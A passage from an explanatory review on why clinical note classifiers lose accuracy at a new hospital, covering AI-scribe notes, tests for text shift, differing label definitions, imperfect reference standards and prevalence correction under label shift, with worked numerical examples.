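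The evidence on how much copied text harms classifiers is mixed. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026) cites a 2022 finding by the same group that bloated notes lowered the performance of trained models. Cahoon and colleagues found that removing copied text had almost no effect on newer prompted models.

Public corpora also contain text that no clinician wrote. Before releasing notes for research, a hospital has to remove names, dates and addresses, and it usually puts placeholders in their place. The UW team replaced most of these details with tags such as "[DATE]". Doing the same to shelter names would have destroyed the evidence of homelessness, so the team replaced each one with a random choice from a list of regional shelters. The corpus therefore contains real shelter names, but not with the frequency or in the contexts in which Seattle clinicians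 use them. When a model trained on this corpus is run on a hospital's raw notes, the input contains dates, telephone numbers and surnames where the training data had tags. The San Diego study moved from de-identified notes to raw ones, but so much else changed at the same time that its results cannot show how the placeholders affected accuracy.

The public notes are also old. Clinicians wrote the MIMIC-III notes between 2001 and 2012 and the UW notes between 2008 and 2019. Note-writing changed even within that period. Cahoon and colleagues cite data from nearly three million outpatient notes, in which the median length grew by 60% from 2009 to 2018 and the median share of redundant text rose from 48% to 59%.

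### Notes drafted by AI scribes

These corpora contain no notes drafted by AI scribes, which are a newer development. An AI scribe records the conversation between clinician and patient and drafts a note, which the clinician edits and signs. A classifier trained on notes that clinicians wrote themselves may now have to classify notes written partly by AI.

Castro, McCoy and colleagues (2026), in *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use*, compared about 5,000 notes from annual check-ups that used an AI scribe with the same number from check-ups without a scribe, matched on age, sex, race and past depression. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to rate six groups of psychiatric symptoms in each note from 0 to 10.

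| | AI scribe | Human scribe | No scribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length (characters) | 13,629 | 16,252 | 7,932 |
| Model's rating, low mood and anxiety group | 2.05 | 1.79 | 1.57 |
| Model's rating, sleep and arousal group | 2.84 | 2.43 | 2.05 |
| Patients' mean score on a depression questionnaire | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The model gave higher ratings to the AI-scribed notes in all six groups, although the patients' own answers about depression were the same on average. A classifier that flagged notes above a fixed rating would therefore flag more patients at a hospital with AI scribes. Length cannot be the whole reason, because the notes by human scribes were longer and got lower ratings. It is unclear which ratings were more accurate, because the AI scribes may have recorded real complaints that busy doctors leave out, and the questionnaire covers only depression. Clinicians also chose whether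 to use a scribe, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

Scribes can shorten notes in one setting and lengthen them in another. In *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, emergency notes were 690 characters shorter with a scribe, after adjustment for the patients' condition and other factors. The general practitioners in *Ambient scribe in general practice* got longer notes that recorded fewer symptom details. One reason was that the doctors had not described the physical examination aloud, so the scribe could not record it.

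Clinicians' edits add further variation. In *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*, Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared AI drafts with the signed versions of 71,173 note sections at the University of California, Irvine. Clinicians cut the number of lay terms by 28% and clinical terms by 29%. They sometimes replaced a lay phrase with its clinical equivalent, such as "high blood pressure" with "hypertension", but this accounted for only about 1% of the lay terms they deleted. Of 207 clinicians with enough notes to analyse, 28 rewrote their drafts heavily and four left them untouched. The text a classifier receives therefore depends on who signed the note and on whether the hospital feeds it drafts or final versions.

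AI scribes also make mistakes that clinicians rarely make. *One note in three* (2026) audited three commercial scribes on 142 consultations and found at least one verified failure in 31% of the notes, though the share ranged from 28% to 97% depending on the strictness of the standard. Some scribes recorded what the patient had said as findings from a physical examination, even after telephone calls, where no examination was possible. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues, 2025) tested six scribes on simulated visits and found omissions and text in the wrong section. A classifier that uses section headings to tell a patient's report from a doctor's finding would repeat such errors.

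A well-written note can still differ from the notes a classifier was trained on. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, 18 AI-drafted notes had a slightly higher average quality score than clinicians' notes on the same visits (37.1 against 34.6 out of 40), with the largest gain in organisation. Better organisation may help a human reader but not a classifier trained on disorganised notes.

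Liu and colleagues tested the effect of AI-written text more directly. They inserted AI summaries into MIMIC-III records and had seven language models write an account of each hospital stay. Another model rated the main model's accounts for accuracy on a five-point scale. They scored 0.43 to 0.47 points lower when AI summaries made up half of the record than when the added text was human-written snippets or boilerplate of the same length. In a second experiment, the researchers added a possible diagnosis that the record did not support. The main model repeated it in its account in 25% of cases if the condition often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16% if it does not. Both experiments tested summarising, but a classifier that reacted in the same way would flag patients for conditions that nobody had diagnosed.

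These studies show that the input has changed, and in one case that a model's output changed with it. None of them measured a classifier's sensitivity and specificity on scribe-drafted notes against labels from chart review, so it is still unknown how much accuracy a classifier loses on these notes.

### How to compare two sets of unlabelled notes

A target hospital without labels can still check whether its notes look like the source hospital's if it can get some of the source notes. The most general test is to train a second classifier to tell the two hospitals' notes apart. An analyst takes equal numbers of notes from each hospital, labels each note with its hospital, trains the classifier on some of the patients and computes its AUC on the rest. The closer the AUC is to 1, the more the two sets of notes differ. The classifier's predicted probabilities can also be converted to density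 ratios, which are useful for reweighting the labeled source notes.

A classifier trained to tell two real hospitals' notes apart will usually succeed, because letterheads, date formats and placeholders identify the hospital. The analyst should remove these and compare notes of the same type. The words the classifier relied on most are then more useful than its AUC. If these are template headings, the homelessness classifier may be unaffected, but a word like "undomiciled" would be a reason to worry. Vaez-Ghaemi, Jia and Agrawal (2026) also argue in *Interpreting Dataset Shift in Clinical Notes* that identifying a shift is necessary, but acting on it often requires knowing what kind of shift it is.

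Zhang and Li (2026), in *Learning Clinical Representations Under Systematic Distribution Shift*, used a simple classifier to identify the hospital from embeddings of patient records in a group of hospital systems. It was right 72% of the time. When they trained the embeddings to hide the hospital's identity, its accuracy fell to 40%, and the average AUC at a new hospital for predicting outcomes such as death rose from 0.819 to 0.842. That was still below the 0.867 the model reached at the hospitals where it was trained. The records contained much more than notes, so this is weak evidence about text, but it suggests that making hospitals harder to tell apart removes only part of the loss in performance at a new hospital.

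A second test compares the scores that the original classifier gives to the two sets of notes. Differences in letterheads, or in anything else that does not affect the classifier's output, do not affect the result. A common measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap, across all thresholds, between the shares of notes that score above the threshold at each hospital. For the invented classifier, the flag rates of 22% and 6.7% mean the statistic is at least 0.153. With 1,000 source notes and 50,000 target notes, chance alone would produce a gap above about 0.043 only 5% of the time. The two sets of scores therefore differ, though the reason may be that homelessness is rarer at the target hospital. The test can also miss a difference in wording that causes errors, because a classifier that has not learned the word "undomiciled" will give notes containing it the same low scores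 as notes about patients with homes.

Comparing vocabularies helps to fill that gap. The analyst lists words and phrases that are common in the target notes but rare or absent in the source notes, and a clinician picks out those relevant to the label. *A Cross-institutional Evaluation on Breast Cancer Phenotyping NLP Algorithms* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses a more exact version that requires labels. Its entity coverage ratio is 0 for a term that never appears in the training notes and 1 for a term that always has the same label in both training and test notes. Within the University of Minnesota's own notes, all three types of model tested did fairly well on terms with a ratio above about two thirds. On terms with lower ratios, the largest model, CancerBERT, did clearly better than the two older ones.

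### Does similarity predict the loss?

If accuracy always fell as notes became less similar to the training notes, a hospital could measure the similarity and predict the loss. Khambete and colleagues tested this idea within MIMIC-III. They fine-tuned a language model to decide whether a sentence meant that the patient had a disease, did not have it, or might have it. The 2,955 sentences concerned cancer, heart disease or lung disease. Models trained on one specialty had a mean AUC of 0.92 on held-out sentences from that specialty, 0.87 on test sets that mixed it with others, and 0.83 on other specialties alone.

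The team measured similarity by computing the cosine distance between the embeddings of every training sentence and every test sentence, then taking the median. Cosine distance is 0 when two embeddings point in the same direction and grows as the angle between them widens. Across 49 combinations of training and test sets, AUC tended to fall as the distance rose. But distance explained only 35% of the variation in AUC for "has the disease", 30% for "does not have it" and almost none for "might have it". The relationship is also less certain than the small p-values imply, because the 49 results come from only seven models and are not independent.

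Individual results show how far off a prediction based on distance could be. The model trained on heart disease and tested on lung disease had an AUC of 0.89 for "has the disease", at a distance of 0.242. The model trained on lung disease and tested on cancer had an AUC of only 0.74, at a distance of 0.241. The model trained on cancer and tested on lung disease had an AUC of 0.90, at a distance of 0.242. Because the distance between lung disease and cancer is about the same in both directions, it cannot predict a loss that depends on the direction. Note type may account for part of the difference, because every sentence in the cancer test set came from a discharge summary, whereas most of the lung sentences came from other types of note.

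Zhou and colleagues trained CancerBERT to extract eight kinds of detail about breast cancer, such as tumour size and stage, from Minnesota notes, and tested it on Mayo Clinic notes that annotators had labelled under the same guidelines. Its F1 on the Mayo notes was 0.864, compared with 0.932 for a version trained at Mayo. The similarity between the two collections was only 0.54, on a scale where 1 means identical word use, but it averaged 0.91 for the terms the model had to extract. The closer match in those terms may explain why the loss in F1 was moderate.

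Details with less similar terms tended to lose more F1. The correlation was −0.71 for CancerBERT and −0.68 and −0.35 for the two older types of model. Each correlation is based on only eight kinds of detail, so it would have to be stronger than about 0.71 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Cancer stage is an exception. Its terms had a similarity of 0.997, almost the maximum, yet CancerBERT's F1 for stage at Mayo was 0.83 before it was trained on local notes and 0.95 afterwards. Since the terms barely differed, the model's errors before local training probably came from the text around them.

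The team also tested the reverse case, unfamiliar terms in familiar surrounding text, by replacing the breast cancer terms in Minnesota test notes with terms that occurred only at Mayo. CancerBERT's F1 was 0.62 on these altered notes, and the two older models scored 0.35 and 0.21. All three had done much better on real Mayo notes, most likely because those also contain many terms that are common at both institutions. A hospital would need to know about both sources of error, unfamiliar terms and unfamiliar surrounding text, but an overall similarity score does not separate them.

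### Harmless differences and hidden ones

Two hospitals' notes can differ in ways that leave accuracy unchanged. Suppose that cases come in several styles of writing, and that the classifier's sensitivity for each style, s, is the same at both hospitals. If p is the share of source cases written in a given style and q is the share of target cases, then:

target sensitivity − source sensitivity = sum over styles of (q − p) × s

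The invented classifier catches 97.5% of plainly worded cases and 60% of indirectly worded ones. When indirect wording rises from 20% to 50% of cases, its sensitivity changes by (0.5 − 0.8) × 0.975 + (0.5 − 0.2) × 0.60, or about −0.11. If it caught 90% of both kinds, its sensitivity would stay at 0.90 for any mix of styles, even though the notes would look just as different from the source notes.

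Cahoon and colleagues found that a large change to patient records had little effect on accuracy. Their program strips out templates and repeated copies. In a sample of 1,000 Stanford patients it removed 47% of the text, so almost any test could distinguish the stripped records from the originals. Yet when language models extracted facts from the records of liver transplant and obstetric patients, the average F1 with stripped notes was between 0.009 lower and 0.004 higher than with the full notes. The program was designed to remove only redundant text, so a difference of the same size between two hospitals might affect accuracy more.

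The opposite case, a difference that causes many errors but is hard to detect, is more dangerous. Suppose that 2% of the invented target hospital's notes are cases, and that half of these cases use the word "undomiciled", which never appears in the source notes. If the classifier misses every case with that word and nothing else differs, its sensitivity would be about 0.45 instead of 0.90. But only 1% of the target hospital's notes contain the word, so even a perfect test for it would separate the hospitals with an AUC of 0.505. With 1,000 notes from each hospital, guessing at random which hospital each note came from would often give an AUC between 0.475 and 0.525.

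The flag rate might not reveal the problem either. If 2% of notes are cases, a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 6.7% of notes. It would still flag 6.7% if its sensitivity fell to 0.45 and its specificity to 0.941, because a slightly higher rate of false alarms among the many non-cases would offset the drop in correctly flagged cases.

A vocabulary list would catch this error, since "undomiciled" would appear in about 500 of the 50,000 target notes and in none from the source. It would miss a local habit of writing "staying with his cousin for now", which contains no unusual words. Comparing the text also cannot show whether reviewers at the two hospitals would label identical notes differently.

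## Do the labels mean the same thing at both hospitals?

A classifier's accuracy is its agreement with a reference standard, so changing the labelling rule can change the accuracy even when the notes and the classifier's flags stay the same.

In the invented homelessness example, 40 of the 200 cases among the 1,000 source notes had indirect wording, and the classifier flagged 24 of those 40. Suppose all 40 concern patients who lost their homes and are staying with friends or relatives, but the target hospital counts only people in shelters or on the street as homeless. Its reviewers would label those 40 notes as non-cases, and the 24 flags would become false alarms.

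| Same 1,000 notes, same flags | Source definition | Narrower definition |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 200 | 160 |
| Correctly flagged | 180 | 156 |
| False alarms | 40 | 64 |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.975 |
| PPV | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Accuracy | 0.94 | 0.93 |

Moving a classifier in the other direction could do more harm. A classifier trained under the narrower definition might learn not to flag any of the 40 notes. Its sensitivity would then be 0.975 at its own hospital and 0.78 at one that uses the broader definition.

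### Four corpora, four sets of guidelines

The classic demonstration concerns negation detection, which means deciding whether a note says that a patient does not have something, as in "no wheezing". *Negation's Not Solved* (Wu, Miller and colleagues, 2014) tested a set of keyword rules called NegEx and a trained classifier on four labelled corpora. SHARP contains radiology notes from the Mayo Clinic and breast cancer notes from Group Health in Seattle. The i2b2 corpus is mostly discharge summaries from Boston and Pittsburgh. MiPACQ mixes Mayo notes with doctors' questions and encyclopaedia articles, and the NegEx test set comes from 120 Pittsburgh reports. The researchers gave both programs the terms that annotators had marked, so the programs only had to decide which were negated.

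| F1 for negated terms | SHARP | i2b2 | MiPACQ | NegEx test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegEx rules | 0.623 | 0.821 | 0.713 | 0.953 |
| Trained on SHARP | 0.935 | 0.807 | 0.612 | 0.873 |
| Trained on i2b2 | 0.747 | 0.936 | 0.719 | 0.954 |
| Trained on MiPACQ | 0.729 | 0.826 | 0.736 | 0.593 |
| Trained on NegEx test set | 0.586 | 0.811 | 0.706 | – |

The rules' F1 of 0.953 was close to a same-hospital result, because researchers had developed a version of them on similar reports from the same medical centre. The same rules scored 0.623 on SHARP. Models trained on a single other corpus scored from 0.593 to 0.954 on the NegEx test set, while models trained on local notes scored 0.935 on SHARP and 0.936 on i2b2. SHARP's test set has only 48 negated terms, so its scores are imprecise, but the advantage of local training was statistically significant there, though not on MiPACQ.

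Some of these losses come from the labels. The i2b2 annotators marked a problem as absent whenever the note's author meant that it was absent, so "afebrile" (without fever) counts as negated. The other three corpora require a separate negating word such as "no", so "afebrile" doesn't count as negated there. A current language model can interpret "afebrile" correctly, but the word's meaning doesn't indicate which convention the annotators followed.

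But this rule cannot explain most of the loss. Terms that contain their own negation, including abbreviations such as "NAD" for "no acute distress", make up 8.3% of the negated terms in i2b2. A program that missed all of them, but otherwise did as well as the locally trained model, would lose about 0.04 in F1. The models trained on other corpora lost 0.11 to 0.13.

The guidelines also differ in which terms to mark. SHARP and MiPACQ include drugs, procedures and parts of the body, whereas i2b2 and the NegEx test set cover only symptoms, diseases and similar findings. Of the three outside models tested on MiPACQ, the one trained on SHARP did worst despite the similar guidelines, which suggests that these differences were not the main problem. Wu and colleagues concluded that guidelines were one factor among several and that none fully explained the losses. They could not directly measure how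 much of the loss was due to guidelines, because no corpus had been labelled under more than one set.

### Later tests

Keeping the labelling rules fixed and changing only the text is one way to separate the two causes. Miller, Laparra and Bethard (2021), in *Domain adaptation in practice*, fine-tuned a small language model on notes about colon cancer. Its F1 for negation was 0.950 on other colon cancer notes and 0.833 on brain cancer notes from the same institution, which the same annotators had labelled under the same guidelines. Changing the text therefore lowered F1 by about 0.12 even though the labelling rules stayed the same. F1 was 0.583 on the team's own notes about pulmonary hypertension, which were labelled in a separate annotation project. Differences in labelling may explain part of the further 0.25 drop, but the patients and the type of care also differed.

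Developers can try to adapt a model using the target hospital's unlabelled notes. Miller, Bethard and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Clinical Negation Detection*, tried several methods on 12 pairs of corpora, and the best raised the average F1 only from 0.71 to 0.74. In *Does BERT need domain adaptation for clinical negation detection?*, BERT, an early language model, did best on average without any added adaptation. We would expect both results if part of the loss comes from the labels, since unlabelled notes don't show how a hospital's reviewers would label them.

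Hammerla, Lücking and colleagues (2025), in *D-Neg*, removed one inconsistency between negation datasets, most of them not clinical. Some annotators had included the negating word in the stretch of text it negates and others had not, so the team excluded it from that stretch in every dataset. Their reported improvements imply an average F1 for finding the stretch of about 0.95 within a dataset and 0.89 on other datasets, so a gap remained after this correction.

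The reverse experiment keeps the text and the program fixed and changes only the labels. Skeppstedt (2011), in *Negation detection in Swedish clinical text*, ran a Swedish version of NegEx on 558 sentences that contained a negating phrase. Two physicians had split the labelling between them, and a person without medical training had separately labelled every sentence.

| Reference standard | PPV | Sensitivity | F1 |
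|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 0.752 | 0.819 | 0.78 |
| Non-medical rater | 0.690 | 0.899 | 0.78 |

Changing the labeller moved PPV by 0.06 and sensitivity by 0.08, in opposite directions. F1 hardly changed, so a reader who saw only F1 would have concluded that the two standards were interchangeable.

### Definition, evidence and error

Two reference standards can disagree for three reasons, each with a different remedy.

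The hospitals may define the condition differently. *Understanding and Navigating Federal Definitions of Homelessness* (National Center for Homeless Education, 2025) describes several definitions of homelessness in US law. Public schools use one for children and young people, while the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) and the Department of Veterans Affairs' homeless programmes use another. The table compares the schools' definition with HUD's main category, "literally homeless".

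| Where the patient sleeps | Schools' definition | HUD, "literally homeless" |
|---|---|---|
| In a car or an emergency shelter | Yes | Yes |
| With relatives, after losing a home | Yes | No |
| In a motel the family pays for, with no adequate alternative | Yes | No |
| In a motel a charity pays for, with no adequate alternative | Yes | Yes |

One of HUD's other categories covers people who will lose their housing within 14 days and have nowhere else to go. Local definitions also vary. Under the one in King County's *About homelessness*, people forced to stay with a series of friends or relatives may count as homeless. Definitions also change over time. PBS's *Why this widespread form of homelessness is often overlooked and unsupported* describes a Chicago ordinance to extend the city's definition to people in that position. Such a change could make a classifier less accurate even if it stays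 at the same hospital.

Diagnoses have the same problem. The US government's rules for diagnosis codes, CMS and NCHS's *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026), forbid outpatient coders to code a condition that the doctor calls "probable" or "suspected". But the inpatient rule, which RACmonitor's *Don’t be Uncertain about Uncertain Diagnoses* quotes, requires coders to record a diagnosis that is still uncertain at discharge as if it were established. "Probable pneumonia" therefore produces a pneumonia code after an admission but not after a clinic visit, which matters if developers use billing codes as silver labels (cheap, imperfect substitutes for chart review). Rules also differ on past diseases. Skeppstedt's raters counted a disease that the patient had only in the past as negated, and 27% of the negated sentences that the program missed were of this kind.

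Reviewers who use the same definition may still have different evidence. Under HUD's rule, a patient in a motel is literally homeless only if a charity or the government is paying. If the only information in the note is "staying at a motel", a reviewer who reads just the note has to guess who is paying, while one who can open the social worker's file may find out. The San Diego homelessness labels are a more extreme case, since they came from interviews. If the deciding fact is missing from the notes, retraining the classifier on them will not recover it. The hospital would have to give the classifier more of the record or accept a limit on its accuracy.

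The remaining disagreements are mistakes, where a reviewer had the right definition and enough evidence but chose the wrong label. A second reviewer can catch many of them. Vague guidelines make it hard to tell mistakes from differences of definition. Skeppstedt's non-medical rater called 99 sentences ambiguous, while the physicians called 71 ambiguous. The rater may have been less used to clinical writing, but Skeppstedt notes that the rater and the physicians may also have understood the instructions differently.

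### The arithmetic of an imperfect standard

Mistakes in the reference standard change the measured accuracy in a way that can be calculated. Suppose that the classifier gives the correct label for a share a of the notes, and the reference standard for a share r. On a yes-or-no label, the two agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent:

observed agreement = ar + (1 − a)(1 − r)

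With a = 0.95 and r = 0.92, this is 0.874 + 0.004, or about 0.88. The measured accuracy understates the classifier's true accuracy, and even a perfect classifier would score only 0.92. If the source hospital's reviewers were right 98% of the time, the same classifier would score 0.93 there. Its measured accuracy would then be 0.05 lower at the second hospital, entirely because the reviewers there made more errors.

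Errors are often not independent. Let w be the share of notes that the classifier and the reference standard both get wrong. Then:

observed agreement = a + r − 1 + 2w

| Notes that both get wrong (w) | Observed agreement |
|---|---|
| None | 0.87 |
| 0.4% (independent errors) | 0.88 |
| 4% | 0.95 |
| 5% (all of the classifier's errors) | 0.97 |

The measured accuracy is too high whenever the classifier repeats more than half of the reference standard's mistakes. This can happen if the same annotators labelled the training and test sets, because the classifier may have learned their mistakes. It can also happen if reviewers see the classifier's answers first, as in the Michigan epilepsy test. In the extreme case, a classifier that is right 95% of the time at both hospitals would score 97% at the source, where it shares its annotators' mistakes, and 88% at the target, where new reviewers make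 unrelated ones.

For a rare condition, measured sensitivity can be far too low even when reviewers label 99% of notes correctly. Suppose 1,000 of the target hospital's 50,000 notes are cases and the classifier flags 900 of those cases, so its true sensitivity is 0.90. Reviewers recognise every case but also wrongly label 1% of the 49,000 non-cases, or 490 notes, as cases. If the classifier flags 5% of those 490, as it does with other non-cases, its measured sensitivity is about 925 / 1,490 = 0.62.

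Agreement between annotators gives a rough estimate of r. Two equally accurate annotators with independent errors agree on r² + (1 − r)² of the notes. In the Swedish study, the physicians and the non-medical rater agreed on 87.4% of the sentences, which would make each right about 93% of the time. If they shared some mistakes, both were less accurate than that. The calculation also assumes that the annotators use the same definition. If two hospitals define homelessness differently, their reviewers can disagree without either being wrong.

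### What a hospital can check without labelling its own notes

The easiest check is to read the source hospital's annotation guidelines and apply them to a list of borderline patients, such as one sleeping on a friend's couch, one in a motel and one who was homeless last year. The target hospital should then check whether the resulting labels fit its planned use of the flags. If it will use them to refer patients to a HUD programme, HUD's definition is the relevant one. If the source labels came from billing codes, the hospital also needs to know whether the codes were inpatient or outpatient. But written guidelines may not settle every case. Wu and colleagues found that all four sets of guidelines were less precise about negation than about which terms to mark.

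A better check is to have the target hospital's reviewers label some of the source notes under their own rules, without seeing the original labels or the classifier's output. This produces one set of notes labelled under two standards, which the negation study lacked. If privacy rules prevent the source hospital from sharing notes, its own annotators can apply the target's guidelines instead. Suppose the reviewers relabel 100 of the invented source hospital's 200 cases and reject 20. Then an estimated 20% of the source's cases would not count as cases at the target, with a 95% interval of 12% to 28%. The reviewers should also relabel some non-cases, because a definition can be narrower in one respect and broader in another. Relabelling a few notes under the original rules shows how much of the disagreement is ordinary inconsistency.

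The new labels can also be used to measure the classifier's accuracy under the target hospital's definition, though only on source notes. For a prompted model, developers can put the new definition in the prompt and test the new prompt on the same relabelled notes. The published accuracy was measured under the old definition, so it is not evidence of how well the new prompt works.

Relabelled source notes cannot show how often the disputed situations occur at the target hospital, or whether its charts contain the evidence its reviewers need. For example, patients staying with friends made up a fifth of the source cases but might make up half of the target's. The target's unlabelled notes do not provide this information either, because the flag rate would be 6.7% under both definitions of homelessness. An estimate made without target labels therefore needs information from outside those notes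 to allow for a change in the labelling rule.

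## What happens when the condition is rarer or more common at the new hospital?

Under label shift, the hospitals differ only in prevalence, and clinicians at one write up cases and non-cases as clinicians at the other do. Simple algebra can then correct for the difference. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) proves that any fixed classifier keeps its sensitivity and specificity under label shift, but several other measures change.

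Prevalence can also change within one hospital. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) lists seasons, public health measures, shifts in the population and new clinical practices among the reasons.

### Why the flags become less reliable

Let p be the prevalence. True positives make up a share p × sensitivity of all notes, and false alarms make up (1 − p) × (1 − specificity). PPV is the share of flags that are true positives:

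PPV = p × sensitivity / [p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)]

At the invented source hospital, where 20% of notes are cases, the share of flagged notes that are cases is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.04) = 0.82. If 2% of the target hospital's notes are cases, the share falls to 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.049) = 0.27. Among the 50,000 target notes, the classifier would flag 900 of the 1,000 cases, but it would also flag 2,450 notes about patients with homes. Nearly three quarters of the flags would be wrong, although the classifier is as good as before at telling cases from non-cases.

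| Measure | Prevalence 2% | Prevalence 20% (source) | Prevalence 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| PPV | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Negative predictive value | 0.998 | 0.974 | 0.934 |
| F1 | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Accuracy | 0.949 | 0.940 | 0.930 |
| Flag rate | 6.7% | 22% | 39% |

AUC and balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) also stay the same.

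As cases become rarer, accuracy rises while PPV and F1 fall. Accuracy equals p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × specificity, so it gets closer to the specificity of 0.95. A hospital that looked only at accuracy would conclude that the classifier worked slightly better at a prevalence of 2%.

For a rare condition, PPV depends mostly on specificity. To keep a PPV of 0.82 at a prevalence of 2%, the classifier would need a specificity of about 0.996. At that specificity, it would raise roughly three false alarms among the source hospital's 800 non-cases, instead of 40.

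The same arithmetic partly explains why the homelessness model's F1 fell from 0.92 in Boston to 0.07 in San Diego, where cases were much rarer. If the model's sensitivity and PPV in Boston were both 0.92, the change in prevalence alone would have lowered its F1 to about 0.44. The rest of the drop must have another cause, which is consistent with the fall in AUC.

### Estimating prevalence from the flag rate

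The target hospital does not know its prevalence, but under label shift it can calculate it from the flag rate. Flags consist of true positives and false alarms, so:

flag rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which two epidemiologists published in 1978:

p = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the classifier flags 6.7% of notes, the estimated prevalence is (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.017 / 0.85 = 2%. The hospital can then use this prevalence to calculate PPV, F1 and accuracy without labelling any notes.

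Errors in specificity matter most. At a true prevalence of 2%, false alarms account for 4.9 of the 6.7 percentage points in the flag rate, so a small error in the false alarm rate has a large effect on the remaining 1.8 points, which come from true cases.

| True specificity at the target | Estimated prevalence | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | −0.4% (impossible) | – |
| 0.94 | 0.8% | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 2.0% | 0.27 |
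| 0.96 | 3.1% | 0.42 |

An error in sensitivity matters much less here. If the true sensitivity were 0.80 instead of 0.90, the estimated prevalence would be 2.3% and the PPV would still be 0.27.

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) explains that an estimate below 0 or above 1 means the assumed sensitivity and specificity could not have produced the observed rate. The negative result in the table is an example. A classifier with a specificity of 0.93 would flag at least 7% of notes even if no patient were homeless, but the observed flag rate was 6.7%. Unless sampling error explains the difference, the specificity cannot be 0.93.

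Edwards and colleagues also show how imprecise the estimate can be when the validation sample is small. In a study in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. Another study measured the test's sensitivity as 0.941 and its specificity as 0.969. The formula lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four fifths of the variance comes from the specificity, which the other study measured on only 32 women without HIV.

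The invented source hospital has 800 non-cases, so its estimate is more precise, but still not very useful. The standard error is 0.9 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval for prevalence of about 0.2% to 3.8%, and the PPV could be anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.50. Running the classifier on more target notes would hardly help, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the source hospital's measurement of specificity. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study on extracting mentions of pregnancy from police crash reports, cites research that found the same problem in medical testing, where the bias from test errors can exceed the prevalence when prevalence is 1% to 5%.

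Even this interval is approximate. According to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, the original Rogan–Gladen interval performs poorly because it relies on a normal approximation. Edwards and colleagues suggest resampling both the validation data and the new data as one alternative.

### Classifiers with more than two labels

Many classifiers choose among several labels. Suppose a version of the invented classifier labels patients as homeless, unstably housed or stably housed, and the source hospital measured how often it gives each label.

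| Classifier's answer | True label: homeless | True label: unstably housed | True label: stably housed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeless | 80% | 10% | 1% |
| Unstably housed | 15% | 70% | 4% |
| Stably housed | 5% | 20% | 95% |

This table is a confusion matrix, and each row gives one equation. For example, the share of target notes that the classifier labels "homeless" equals 0.80 × the prevalence of homelessness + 0.10 × the prevalence of unstable housing + 0.01 × the prevalence of stable housing. If the classifier labels 3.3% of the target notes as homeless, 9.5% as unstable housing and 87.2% as stable housing, solving the three equations gives true prevalences of 2%, 8% and 90%. Counting the classifier's labels would overstate homelessness by more than half.

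Solving the equations amounts to inverting the matrix. Lipton and colleagues set out three conditions for this to work:

- Notes with a given true label must read the same at both hospitals.
- Every label that occurs at the target must also occur at the source.
- The matrix must be invertible, which means that no label's column can be a combination of the others.

The equations can work with an inaccurate classifier as long as its errors are known. But if the classifier gave the same mix of answers for homeless and unstably housed patients, the equations could not separate the two groups. With two labels, this happens when sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, which makes the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen formula zero. If the matrix is close to that point, the equations can still be solved, but the estimates are very imprecise.

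Lee, Ma and Zhao (2023), in *Doubly Flexible Estimation under Label Shift*, give an example with three labels but only two possible observations. Although label shift holds exactly, the first label could make up anything from 0% to about 18% of the target population without changing the observed data. Similarly, a hospital cannot recover three prevalences from a classifier that outputs only yes or no.

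These methods also require the two hospitals to use the same set of labels. *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping* (2026) tested a case where the target cohort's annotation standard omits one of the source cohort's classes. The prevalence estimates did not reveal that the class was missing, so the researchers had to learn this from the documentation.

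### Using the scores as well as the flags

The flag rate counts a note that barely passes the threshold the same as one that is almost certainly a case. The expectation-maximisation (EM) method uses the classifier's predicted probabilities instead. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker introduced it for this purpose in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*. The method alternates between adjusting each note's probability to the current estimate of prevalence and averaging the adjusted probabilities to get a new estimate.

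To adjust a probability, the analyst converts it to odds and multiplies them by the new prevalence odds divided by the old ones. Suppose prevalence is 20% at the source hospital and 2% at the target, which gives prevalence odds of 1 to 4 and 1 to 49. A note with a probability of 0.80 at the source has odds of 4 to 1. At the target, its odds fall to 4 × 4/49 = 0.33, a probability of 0.25. To flag only notes that are more likely than not to be cases, the target hospital would have to raise the threshold on the original scores from 0.50 to about 0.92, and it would then miss more cases.

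For the invented classifier, a flagged note at the source has an 82% chance of being a case and an unflagged note has a 2.6% chance. Averaging these probabilities over the target's flagged and unflagged notes gives a first prevalence estimate of 7.9%. Adjusting the probabilities to that prevalence and averaging again gives 4.9%. The next round gives 3.7%, and the estimate eventually settles at 2.0%.

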